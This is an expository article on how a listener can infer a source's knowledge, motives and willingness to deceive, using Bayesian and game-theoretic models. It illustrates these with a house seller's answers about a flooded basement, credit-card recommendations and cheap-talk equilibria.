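# Inferring a source's knowledge, motives and honesty in order to predict its answers

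## What is a source's hidden state, and why would a forecaster model it?

A source's hidden state is the set of facts about it that shape what it says but that a listener cannot observe, chiefly what it knows, what it wants from the listener, and how willing it is to deceive. The source may be a person, a document, an organisation or an AI system. What it says is called its report, and the report may differ from the truth. Philosophers and mathematicians have long studied this gap under the heading of testimony, and psychologists and computer scientists now build formal models of it. Much of this work is based on the idea that predicting a source's answers well, and judging which of them are true, requires a model of its hidden state.

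A buyer asks a house seller whether the basement has ever flooded, and she says no. She may have lived there for thirty years, checked the basement after every storm and never seen water. She may have inherited the house last spring and be guessing. Or she may have seen it flood four winters ago and be lying. The buyer hears the same answer in each case. It is very useful from the long-time resident, of little use from the heir, and harmful from the liar if the buyer believes it.

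Statisticians call the chain of causes that produces the observed data the data-generating process. Here the data are the seller's one-word answer, and the chain runs from the basement's history, through what she has seen or heard of it, to what she wants and what she is prepared to say. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that can only be inferred from what is observed. The seller's hidden state is a set of latent variables. The basement's history is also latent to the buyer, but it is a fact about the house, not the seller, and the buyer has to learn about both from that answer.

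People who draft disclosure forms for house sales have run into this difficulty. A bill text from the New York State Senate includes a form on which sellers must answer from their "actual knowledge" and tick "unknown" where they do not know. The heir who would otherwise guess "no" can tick that box instead, but it does not stop the liar from answering "no". The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *Seller's disclosure applies to past flooding too* describes a homeowner who first found water in her basement during some of the worst flooding the state had seen. She asked what she could do about the seller, who had not told her six years earlier that there might be a problem. Many questions on the Pennsylvania form ask what sellers are "aware of", so a seller who knows of a flood in 1972 has to disclose it, and one who knows of none has nothing to disclose. Her complaint therefore depended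 on what the seller had known, which she could not inspect, and the water in her basement was not enough to settle it.

### Knowledge, motivation and willingness to deceive

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a careful listener has to assess both the speaker's competence on the topic and her motivation for communicating. Competence is how likely she is to know the right answer. They use "vigilance" to mean guarding against being misinformed, which includes adjusting trust to the speaker's competence and motivation. On their account, a reliable informant has genuine information and intends to share it. She can fail to share it out of malevolence or out of indifference, when she asserts something she does not regard as true because she does not much care. The heir who guesses arguably fails both requirements, since she lacks the information and does not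 mind passing off a guess as an answer.

Sperber and colleagues thought a source's motives were a greater problem than its competence. Other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things we don't, so even relying blindly on their competence would usually benefit us. But their interests seldom match ours exactly. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, such as getting a buyer to sign a contract. The speaker does best by saying whatever is most likely to have that effect, whether or not it is true.

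Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives a much older list of three kinds of speaker who make false statements or give bad advice. Some form a false opinion because they lack good sense. Others hold a true opinion but, from bad character, do not say what they think. The third kind are sensible and upright but not well disposed to their hearers, and may fail to recommend what they know to be best. A source who lacks goodwill may therefore leave things out, like a seller who answers truthfully about the basement but never mentions the stream behind the garden.

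*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a psychology paper that builds on *Epistemic Vigilance*, divides a source's motivation into incentives and intentions. Incentives are what the source gains or loses from the listener's reaction. Intentions come down to benevolence, the weight the source gives to the listener's interests against its own, which the paper models on a scale from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure altruism). A woman selling to her daughter may have the same money at stake as one selling to a stranger, but give the buyer's interests much more weight.

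That model has no separate term for a reluctance to lie. The speaker tends to choose whatever recommendation will steer the listener to the action with the best weighted payoff. But two sellers may both remember the flood, stand to lose the same sum and care equally little about the buyer, and one of them still cannot bring herself to say something false to the buyer's face. It is therefore worth modeling willingness to deceive separately, where deception means saying or withholding something in order to make the listener believe what the source thinks is false. This adds one more unknown to infer from the same "no".

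A difference in knowledge alone can also change the answer. An honest seller who was at home when the basement flooded will tell a buyer who asks, however much she wants the sale. If she was abroad that winter and her tenant mopped up without telling her, she will say the basement hasn't flooded, though she is just as honest and has the same money at stake.

For a change in motive alone there is a worked case from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. A witness watches someone draw one number from an urn of a thousand and announces that it was 79. The witness is never mistaken and deceives one time in ten. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, then on the occasions when he deceives he will hit on 79 only once in 999, and the announcement deserves a belief of 9/10. Laplace then supposes that the witness has staked money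 on 79, so that when he deceives he names it one time in nine. The two ways of arriving at the announcement now compare as follows:

- 79 came up and he tells the truth: 1/1000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000.
- Another number came up and he falsely names 79: 999/1000 × 1/10 × 1/9, or 111 in 10,000.

The probability that 79 really came up is 9/(9 + 111), or 7.5 per cent. The witness knows as much as before and deceives as often. Laplace allowed that the stake might also make him more truthful when 79 does come up, but even if he always told the truth then, the probability would rise only to 10/121, a little over 8 per cent.

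A witness can be mistaken, dishonest, both or neither, and Laplace considered all four cases in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter from 1820. A seller who wrongly believes that her basement once flooded, and denies it to deceive the buyer, is both mistaken and dishonest, but her report is true. Checking whether a report is true therefore doesn't settle whether its source is honest. If *p* is the probability that a witness does not try to deceive and *r* the probability that he is not mistaken, then his report on a question with only two possible answers is true with probability *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). When *p* and *r* are both 0.9, this probability is 0.82, which includes a 0.01 probability that he is mistaken and lies. Laplace conceded that his general formula assumed a liar had no motive to choose one falsehood over another, and that such motives would be very difficult to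 include.

People respond to why a source might be wrong, though not always to their advantage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* reports a talk by the psychologist Barbara Spellman, who contrasted a confident but possibly deceptive mechanic with a trustworthy friend who is only guessing. In her experiments with Lee Hendricks, participants chose between a certain win and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. They were more reluctant to take the chance when the uncertainty was attributed to a deceptive source than when it was attributed to an ignorant one. Spellman concluded that suspicion made people more conservative without making them better at deciding. The reason for the uncertainty should make no difference when the odds are fixed at 80 per cent. Outside the laboratory, buyers aren't told the odds, and the reason matters a good deal because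 it indicates which answers to doubt. If a buyer asks whether a product has a fault, an ignorant seller's "yes" is about as doubtful as her "no", whereas a seller who wants the sale has a reason to say "no" falsely and hardly any to say "yes" falsely.

All three components can vary from one situation to another. Sperber and colleagues point out that an informant may be competent on one topic but not another, and benevolent towards one audience but not another, so trust should depend on topic, audience and circumstances. They add that judging trust this precisely takes effort, and that people often rely on a general impression instead.

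A listener can still learn something about a source on one question and use it on another. Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, built a model in which a listener infers a source's knowledgeability, helpfulness and bias from its ratings of a topic the listener has some experience of. The listener then carries over its estimates of knowledgeability and helpfulness to a new topic, but not its estimate of bias, which is specific to each topic. In the house sale, the buyer might ask about the roof, which her surveyor has already inspected, before asking about the basement. This helps only to the extent that a seller who knows her roof also knows her basement. The model assumes she does, but Sperber and colleagues' remarks on competence give some reason to doubt it. In the simulations, a listener whose own few experiences had all been good came to trust sources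 that gave the top rating and distrust the others, so a listener whose experience is unrepresentative will mark down a source that is right.

### Predicting the answer and predicting the truth

A forecaster may want to predict what a source will say, or to infer what is true from what the source has said. At a house viewing, for example, the seller's estate agent wants to predict the seller's answers, while the buyer wants to use those answers to learn about the house. The same model of the seller can help both of them.

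Write *T* for the truth about the basement, *H* for the seller's hidden state and *R* for her report. P(*T*) is the prior, the probability of a flood before anyone has asked the seller anything. P(*R* | *T*, *H*) is a likelihood, the probability of that report supposing that *T* and *H* are as stated. A vertical bar means "given". A model of the source assigns a probability to every combination:

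P(*T*, *H*, *R*) = P(*T*) × P(*H* | *T*) × P(*R* | *T*, *H*)

The middle term is there because what a seller knows depends partly on what happened. Nobody remembers a flood that never came.

To predict the answer, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the seller says no, which gives P(*R*). To predict the truth, the buyer applies Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the report given the truth into the probability of the truth given the report:

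P(*T* | *R*) = P(*R* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*R*)

Here P(*R* | *T*) is an average over the seller's possible hidden states, each weighted by its probability. The denominator is the agent's answer. With *H* in place of *T*, the same rule gives the buyer's revised opinion of the seller. Laplace was careful about what counts as evidence in such a calculation. In his urn example, the observed event is the witness announcing 79, and a draw of 79 is only one possible cause of that announcement.

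Log loss is a common way to score forecasts of this kind. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1, one who gave it 0.5 loses about 0.7, and one who gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6. If the forecaster gave it a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating the probability they actually believe.

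A forecaster can predict a source's answers perfectly and still be badly wrong about the facts. Suppose some basements in a town flood, but every home seller says "no" when asked whether theirs does. A trusting forecaster believes that all the basements are dry and all the sellers are honest. A suspicious one believes that some basements flood and that every seller would deny it. Both predict "no" with certainty, so both have a log loss of zero on the sellers' answers. But if they have to predict whether each basement floods, the trusting forecaster is certain that it doesn't and takes an infinite loss at the first one that does. The suspicious forecaster treats the "no" as uninformative and keeps its prior. More answers from the same sellers can't show which forecaster is right. That requires other evidence, such as inspections of a few basements.

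### A strong and a weak form of the principle

In its strong form, the principle is that a forecaster must model the source's hidden state in some way to predict its answers well or to tell which of them are true. In its weak form, it is that a forecaster with such a model will do better, at least some of the time, than one who has only a record of past answers.

The town where every seller answers "no" is already a problem for the strong form, since a tally of past answers predicts the next one perfectly. Predicting the truth seems to suit the strong form better, but a forecaster with old answers and later inspections could count how often "no" had turned out to be right, and use that rate without knowing the reason for it. The rate would hold as long as the same mix of sellers answered under the same pressures. If a new law made sellers pay for floods they had concealed, the rate would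 be out of date, but a forecaster who had modelled the sellers' motives could at least say which way their answers would move. Which form is right depends on how often the pressures change and whether a long enough record would already contain such changes. Both points can be tested, and the test follows the discussion of the arithmetic of a single answer and the effect of incentives.

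## How much should one answer change what you believe?

Suppose that the buyer, before she asks anything, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the basement has flooded. The seller knows the basement's history with probability 0.8, and otherwise guesses "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If she knows that the basement has stayed dry, she says so. If she knows that it flooded, she denies it with probability 0.4, a figure that in practice depends on what the lie could gain or cost her. She can then arrive at "no" in four ways:

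| Basement | Seller | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded | Knows, and lies | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |
| Flooded | Doesn't know, and guesses "no" | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.030 |
| Dry | Knows, and tells the truth | 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.560 |
| Dry | Doesn't know, and guesses "no" | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.070 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.756, which is the probability the buyer should give to a "no" before she asks. The two rows with a flooded basement add up to 0.126. Dividing that by 0.756 gives 16.7 per cent, the chance of flooding that the buyer should still allow for after hearing "no". The same figures give the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule:

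P("no" | flooded) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42

P("no" | dry) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

Dividing the top row by 0.756 gives a 12.7 per cent chance that this "no" was a lie. There is a further 4 per cent chance that it was a wrong guess, so the total chance of flooding is 16.7 per cent. A buyer who allowed for ignorance but not for lying would put P("no" | flooded) at only 0.10 and estimate the chance of flooding at 4.5 per cent, a little over a quarter of the right figure.

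If the seller says "yes", the chance of flooding rises to 71.3 per cent. Although she never knowingly invents a flood, the chance isn't higher because she rarely says "yes", and about four in ten of her "yes" answers are guesses.

### Likelihood ratios

The same sum is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a report if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The buyer multiplies her odds on the claim by that ratio. Before she asks, the odds on a dry basement are 7 to 3. A "no" is 0.90/0.42, or 2.14, times as probable if the basement is dry as if it flooded, so the odds become 5 to 1, which is again a one-in-six chance of flooding. A "yes" has a ratio of 0.58/0.10, or 5.8, in favour of flooding. If the seller never lied, both ratios would be 9. The seller's lies make "no" much weaker evidence, and they also weaken "yes" somewhat, because guesses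 make up a larger share of the "yes" answers.

Only the ratio counts, so a liar can be as useful as an honest expert. If an expert is right 95 per cent of the time, her reports have a ratio of 19. Someone who knows just as much but always says the opposite of what she believes is right 5 per cent of the time, so her reports have a ratio of 1/19. A listener who knows that she lies can reverse each report and learn just as much from it. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) give the example of a traveller who should turn right because a systematic liar has told her that her destination is to the left.

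But the traveller has to know that he is a liar. If she thinks he is equally likely to be the expert or the liar, she will expect him to say "left" half the time wherever the destination is. The ratio is then 1, so her belief doesn't change, even though the man almost certainly knows the way. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) shows that reports of this kind drop out of the formula for the updated belief. His answer may still be useful later, because if she finds out that he always lies, she can work out what he knew.

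### Updating on the source as well as the claim

An answer should also change what the buyer thinks of the seller. In the house sale, a "yes" lowers the chance that the seller knows her basement's history from 80 to 59 per cent, and a "no" raises it to 87 per cent. This is because the buyer thought flooding was improbable, and reports of improbable things are more likely to be guesses.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, have a simpler model that makes this effect easy to see. Their source is either fully reliable, and reports whatever is the case, or a randomiser, which says "yes" with a fixed probability *a* whatever the facts are. If *h* is the prior probability of the claim and *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable, then after a "yes":

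P(claim | "yes") = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

P(reliable | "yes") = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Suppose the buyer asks whether a famous painter once lived in the house, which she thinks 10 per cent likely, and the seller says yes. If *r* and *a* are both one half, her belief that the painter lived there rises from 10 to 25 per cent, while her belief that the seller is reliable falls from 50 to 17 per cent. A yes lowers her trust in the seller whenever *h* is less than *a*.

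Falling trust in a source can undo some of the support its earlier answers gave. Bovens and Hartmann show that, when a hypothesis has several testable consequences, a second favourable report from the same source can make the hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. Suppose a buyer starts out thinking there is an even chance that the owner looked after the house. The buyer asks whether she serviced the boiler and whether she cleared the gutters. Each is 50 per cent likely if she looked after the house and 10 per cent likely if she didn't. The seller has only a 30 per cent chance of being reliable, and would otherwise say "yes" 90 per cent of the time. The first "yes" raises the probability that the owner looked after the house to 54 per cent. The second lowers it to 53, because the buyer now has good reason to think that this seller would probably say yes whatever the truth was.

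Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable source is merely uninformative. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also allows for sources that are worse than chance. In his version, as *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) sets it out, the listener spreads her belief over every reliability *x* from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (random) to 0 (always wrong). If *m* is the average of that distribution and *P* her belief in the claim, a report in its favour changes her belief to

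*mP* / (*mP* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *P*))

She then multiplies the weight she gives to each *x* by *xP* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *P*) and rescales. Reports she already found plausible therefore raise her trust, and implausible ones lower it. If *m* is below one half, a report in favour of a claim counts against it. If *m* is exactly one half, the report does not change her belief in the claim.

The two models differ most clearly when a source contradicts itself. If it answers the same question "yes", "yes" and then "no", Bovens and Hartmann's listener concludes that it must be a randomiser and goes back to her prior. Olsson's listener concludes only that the source is fallible, and still leans towards "yes".

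A model that allows for liars can still fail to detect one. Suppose a listener in Olsson's model has no view on a claim and mildly trusts the source, with an average *m* of two thirds (the distribution with density 2*x*). The source tells her the same lie three times. Her belief in it rises to 67, 80 and then 90 per cent, and her trust in the source rises to 75 per cent, because each report agrees with what the earlier ones led her to believe. If she had never revised her trust, her belief would have reached 89 per cent, so revising it made almost no difference to what she believed.

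Olsson's equations also overstate how much the three reports support the claim. They track belief in the claim and trust in the source separately, but after one report the two are linked. If the claim is false, the source is probably a poor one, so another false report from it is to be expected. A calculation that kept this link would give 80 per cent after three reports, not 90, though each repetition of the lie would still make the listener more confident. It would also give the same result whatever order mixed reports arrived in, which Olsson's equations don't. However, the listener would have to remember every report and redo the calculation each time.

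Both models also assume that the listener has an accurate idea of how her source behaves. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a person who doubts this. She gives a weight τ (her trust) to the description of the source that she has heard, gives the rest to some alternative description, and updates both by Bayes' rule. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so improbable that the reader may suspect a scam. Suppose the acquaintance has a 1 per cent chance of being in trouble, and would send such an email with probability 0.01 if she were and 0.001 if she weren't. A reader with complete trust ends up with a 9 per cent belief that the acquaintance is in trouble. A reader who allows a 1 per cent chance that a scammer has the email account, and would send such an email one time in ten, ends up with a 5 per cent belief that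 the acquaintance is in trouble and only a 52 per cent belief that she wrote the email. If the acquaintance were less likely to send such an email, but the ratio of 0.01 to 0.001 stayed the same, the trusting reader's conclusion would not change, while the other reader would suspect a scam more strongly.

### Ignorance or deceit

If a seller says "no" and the basement turns out to have flooded, the chance that she lied is 0.32/0.42, or 76 per cent, given the figures above. But this depends entirely on those figures being right, and a different seller could give the same answers.

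Suppose a second seller never lies, but knows the basement's history with probability only 0.48. When she doesn't know, she says "no" 81 per cent of the time, since people who have never seen water in a basement tend to assume that it is dry. Her chance of saying "no" is 0.52 × 0.81, or 0.42, if the basement flooded, and 0.48 + 0.42, or 0.90, if it is dry. These are the same as the first seller's figures. When two explanations give the same probability to everything an observer could see, the observations can't favour either, which statisticians call an identification problem. The observer couldn't tell the ignorant seller from the lying one even with a thousand answers to the same question from sellers like them and a full inspection after each sale.

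The difference doesn't matter to a buyer who cares only about this basement, because "no" leaves a 16.7 per cent chance of flooding either way. It matters if she also relies on the seller for other information. The lying seller is a good guide to anything that seller has no reason to hide, whereas the honest one is a mediocre guide to the whole house.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) models insiders and market "gurus" whose private information is good but imperfect. Because even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, the public can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. A dishonest guru can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being sure of it.

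### Questions whose answers the listener already knows

One remedy is to ask the source something the listener can check. Bovens and Hartmann describe archaeologists who test a dating technique on objects that already have a date carved on them. In their model, a reliable technique is always right, while an unreliable one gives random results and is right with probability *a*. Each correct result therefore multiplies the odds that the technique is reliable by 1/*a*. If *a* is one half, two correct results raise the probability that it is reliable from 50 to 80 per cent. A single wrong result would prove it unreliable.

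Real sources are rarely so clear-cut. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the source's record. In their model, if a source has given *c* right answers and *w* wrong ones, its next report has a likelihood ratio of (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1). For a source with eight right answers and two wrong ones, the ratio is 3. For a source with no record, the ratio is 1, so its report should not change your belief.

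A record like this still doesn't separate knowledge from honesty, so the buyer needs to ask different kinds of question. Suppose she has read the date on the boiler and asks whether it is more than ten years old, which the seller has no reason to lie about. If both sellers guess evenly when they don't know, the lying seller, who knows more, would be right 90 per cent of the time and the honest seller 74 per cent, so it would take many such questions to tell them apart. If an earlier buyer has told her that he pulled out after a survey, it would be better to ask the seller whether that happened. Any seller would know this, and many would like to deny it. If the lying seller denies it as readily as she denies floods, she will do so 40 per cent of the time and the honest seller never will, so one denial is enough to identify the lying seller. Three truthful answers to questions like this would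 lower the probability that the seller is the lying one from 50 to 18 per cent.

Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, model a listener who judges a source by its ratings of a familiar topic. An expert source has had ten experiences of the thing it rates, and an ignorant one has had only one. To choose a rating, the source adds up how close the rating will bring the listener's beliefs to its own, which counts only if the source is helpful, and how far the rating will push the listener's opinion up or down, which counts only if the source is biased. In the simulations, listeners whose own experience of the familiar topic was mixed trusted a source less after an extreme rating and more after a middling one. Hu and Ho predict that a rational listener can't judge credibility at all without some such "kernel of shared knowledge".

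A strategic source can defeat the method by telling the truth wherever the listener might check. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a listener who is unsure of another person's motives and can judge them only by what that person does. The other person benefits from building a reputation with accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say such models usually have a period of trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy hides knowledge rather than dishonesty. The spy delays using secret information to seem ignorant, and the target becomes less guarded.

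In the house sale, the buyer may learn little from a clean record. Suppose the seller answers every checkable question correctly, until the buyer is certain that the seller knows the house. If the seller would still deny a flood with probability 0.4, her "no" leaves a 14.6 per cent chance of flooding, only slightly below the 16.7 per cent when the probability that she knew was 0.8. If the buyer could instead become certain that the seller was honest, with the probability that she knew still at 0.8, the chance would fall to 4.5 per cent. Checkable questions can test honesty only if the seller doesn't know which ones they are, so the buyer does better not to reveal her survey until she has finished asking.

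### When a second source agrees

The buyer might also ask someone else. Two sources are independent if neither one's report affects the other's. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes independent sources as each attending to the item it is meant to report on. They will still tend to agree, because both are responding to the same facts. But if the buyer already knew the truth, hearing one source would tell her nothing more about what the other will say, so she can multiply their likelihood ratios.

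Suppose a previous owner is as knowledgeable and truthful as the seller, and independent of her. If both say "no", the chance of flooding falls to 8.5 per cent. If one says "no" and the other "yes", it rises to 54 per cent, well above the initial 30 per cent, because "yes" is the stronger evidence. If the second source is instead the seller's agent, who only repeats what the seller told him, his "no" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 16.7 per cent.

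Many sources are neither fully independent of earlier ones nor merely repeating them. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a thunderstorm based on a weather report that is right 80 per cent of the time. The listener starts out thinking a storm is 50 per cent likely, and Alex's prediction raises that to 68 per cent. Jessie's agreement raises it to 82 per cent if she relied on a different report, but only to 76 per cent if she relied on the same one. Her agreement still counts in the second case because it makes it less likely that Alex misreported the forecast. But it doesn't make the forecast itself more accurate, so no number of friends relying on that report could take the listener past 80 per cent. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish shared evidence from sources who confer with each other and sources with a common background, such as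 two doctors with the same training. Each needs a different correction, even though all three can produce the same agreement.

Repetition can mislead language models too. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to judge a yes-or-no question from reports labelled with their origins. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, the models still changed their answers when given eight further reports that only relayed an earlier one. The average shift was about one unit of log-odds, equivalent to a move from 50 to 73 per cent. Adding a penalty for changing the answer when a report contained no new evidence cut this shift by about 90 per cent.

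A second positive result from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than one from a new instrument. Bovens and Hartmann compared the two cases, using *r* for the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* for the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result, whether or not the claim is true. If *r* and *a* are both 0.2 and the claim has an even chance beforehand, two positive results from one instrument raise its probability to 88 per cent, and one from each of two instruments raises it to only 84. An unreliable instrument would seldom give a positive result twice at these values, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. With *r* and *a* at 0.5, two instruments give the stronger evidence, raising the probability to 90 per cent, compared with 83 for one instrument. The argument applies poorly to people because it assumes that an unreliable source's answers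 are independent of each other, and a seller who has lied once will usually repeat the same lie.

Several independent witnesses who agree may inspire more confidence when their report is implausible than when it is plausible, which Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose that each witness has an even chance of being reliable and otherwise names a suspect at random. With two equally likely suspects, one witness makes the named suspect 75 per cent likely to be guilty, and a second who agrees raises that to 90 per cent. With a hundred suspects, one witness makes the named suspect only 50.5 per cent likely to be guilty, but a second who agrees raises that to 99 per cent, because two people guessing at random would rarely pick the same name. If both witnesses have a grudge against the same suspect, as Laplace's witness had a stake in the number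 79, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

All these calculations require the listener to know where her sources got their information, and often she doesn't. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who talks to Alex and Jessie and passes on only his own conclusion. To weigh his report, the listener has to know how he combined theirs and whether he noticed that both had heard the same forecast. She can't work this out from the probability calculus, because it is one of the inputs. A buyer has the same problem when a neighbour tells her that everyone says the house is dry, and she might do best to ask which people said so.

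## How do a source's incentives shape what it says and leaves out?

The buyer's calculations so far have assumed that a seller who knows of a flood will deny it with probability 0.4. That probability should depend on what she stands to gain by denying it and how much she cares about the buyer. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) presents a model that derives such probabilities from a speaker's motives.

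### The speaker's choice and the listener's inference

Let *R*_L be what an action is worth to the listener who takes it, and *R*_S what it is worth to the speaker. The speaker cares about a weighted average of the two:

joint reward = λ*R*_L + (1 − λ)*R*_S

Here λ is her benevolence, from 0 to 1. She considers each thing she could say and imagines how a naive listener, who takes every statement at face value, would act on it. The probability that she chooses an utterance *u* is proportional to

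exp(β × Σ joint reward(*a*) × π(*a* | *u*))

The sum runs over the possible actions *a*, and π(*a* | *u*) is the probability that the naive listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*. β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance. If β is zero, she chooses at random.

The real listener, who is less naive, has some idea of what the speaker would gain and how benevolent she is. He uses Bayes' rule to infer from what she said how much the action is probably worth to him.

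In a simplified case, a friend may recommend a credit card that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the listener, and a commission would be worth 1 to the friend. Suppose she recommends the card with probability σ(4 × joint reward), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts any number into a probability.

| Benevolence λ | Commission | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Belief that the card is good after a recommendation |
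|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

When she earns a commission, the less benevolent friend recommends even a bad card 83 per cent of the time, so the listener learns little about the card from her recommendation. The commission is enough to explain why she recommended it, which gives the listener less reason to think the card is good. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The more benevolent friend would rarely recommend a bad card for the money, so her advice is almost as informative as it would be without a commission.

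Although the commission makes a recommendation less convincing, it makes advice against the card more convincing. If the less benevolent friend doesn't recommend the card, the listener's belief that it is good falls to 23 per cent when there is no commission. When there is one, it falls to 10 per cent, because the friend has passed up money.

The joint reward leaves out any reluctance to lie, which speakers seem to have. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which speakers cared both about saying true things and about how the listener would act. When the two aims conflicted, speakers traded one off against the other by degrees. Such reluctance would make the friend less likely to praise a bad card.

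### Do people discount advice this way?

Oktar and colleagues first tried the model on 77 people, who read about someone recommending a credit card. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports a larger test with 626 American adults, each of whom read about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the sixteen combinations, participants rated how much they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each person cared about them and how desirable each bonus was, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

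Bigger bonuses gave participants a lower opinion of the card, but the effect was weaker when they thought the adviser was benevolent. Across the sixteen combinations, the correlation between the average rating and the model's prediction was 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. The model predicted individuals' ratings less well, with an average correlation of 0.60.

High correlations like these are not strong evidence for this particular model. It had three parameters that the researchers fitted to the participants' answers: the noisiness of the speaker, the noisiness of the naive listener and a rescaling of the benevolence ratings. A much cruder rule, which just subtracts the speaker's incentive from her benevolence, had no fitted parameters and explained slightly more of the variance in the ratings (31.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 for the model). But the model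 better predicted how the effect of a bigger bonus would vary with who gave the advice.

In a second experiment, with 555 participants, the speaker and listener gained together, so the crude rule and the model made different predictions. The speaker and listener split the credit card bonus equally, the houses with high commissions were good ones that had to sell quickly at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The crude rule still subtracts the incentive, so it predicts less trust. In the model, a large reward for the speaker is now a sign that the listener will do well too. In the simplified case above, suppose that the card has a 75 per cent chance of being good if it pays a commission and a 25 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the less benevolent friend recommends the card, the listener is then 78 per cent confident that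 it is good with the commission and 53 per cent confident without it.

Participants trusted advice more when the shared incentive was larger. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average ratings in all three scenarios, while the crude rule's correlations were negative. People might still be switching between two crude rules, adding the incentive when interests are shared and subtracting it when they aren't. The researchers also told participants that the rewards went together, and excluded 83 people who did not understand this. The experiment therefore shows that people can take a shared interest into account once they know about it, but not that they would notice it unprompted.

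Both experiments used vignettes, so nobody earned a bonus or risked choosing a bad card. Participants also saw every size of bonus, which may have drawn their attention to it. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* reports an experiment in which pairs of people answered the same questions online. After making a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer. A competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and reduced the influence of what the second player saw. This is better evidence that people respond to motives in practice, though it doesn't test the exact formula. Researchers have since also used that formula to assess language models.

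### When talk costs nothing

In Oktar and colleagues' model, the speaker expects her listener to be naive. But a seller who knows that buyers are suspicious will choose her words with that in mind, and the buyers will interpret them accordingly. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into models of "verifiable disclosure", in which sources can withhold information but can't lie, and models of "cheap talk", in which they can say anything without penalty.

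Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased source in a cheap-talk model will in effect report only a range containing the truth. Suppose an estate agent knows a house's condition on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The buyer wants to make an offer that matches the condition, and the agent wants the offer to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual offer and the one they wanted.

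Honest, exact ratings can't last here. If the buyer believed every number, the agent would rate a 0.5 house as a 0.6. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.1, the agent would inflate the rating further.

Vaguer language can survive. Suppose the agent says only "poor" or "good", with the cut between them at *t*, and the buyer offers the midpoint of the range that each word covers. "Poor" then brings an offer of *t*/2 and "good" brings (1 + *t*)/2. When the house is exactly at the cut, the agent must be indifferent between the two words, so the offer she wants has to lie halfway between these offers:

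*t* + 0.1 = ½ × (*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2)

This gives *t* = 0.3, so the two offers are 0.15 and 0.65. If the house is at 0.25, the agent would like an offer of 0.35. She says "poor", even though she wants a higher price, because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

A third word would not work. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on cheap talk, that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would take up more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. With a bias of 0.01 there would be room for seven words, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the agent could convey nothing.

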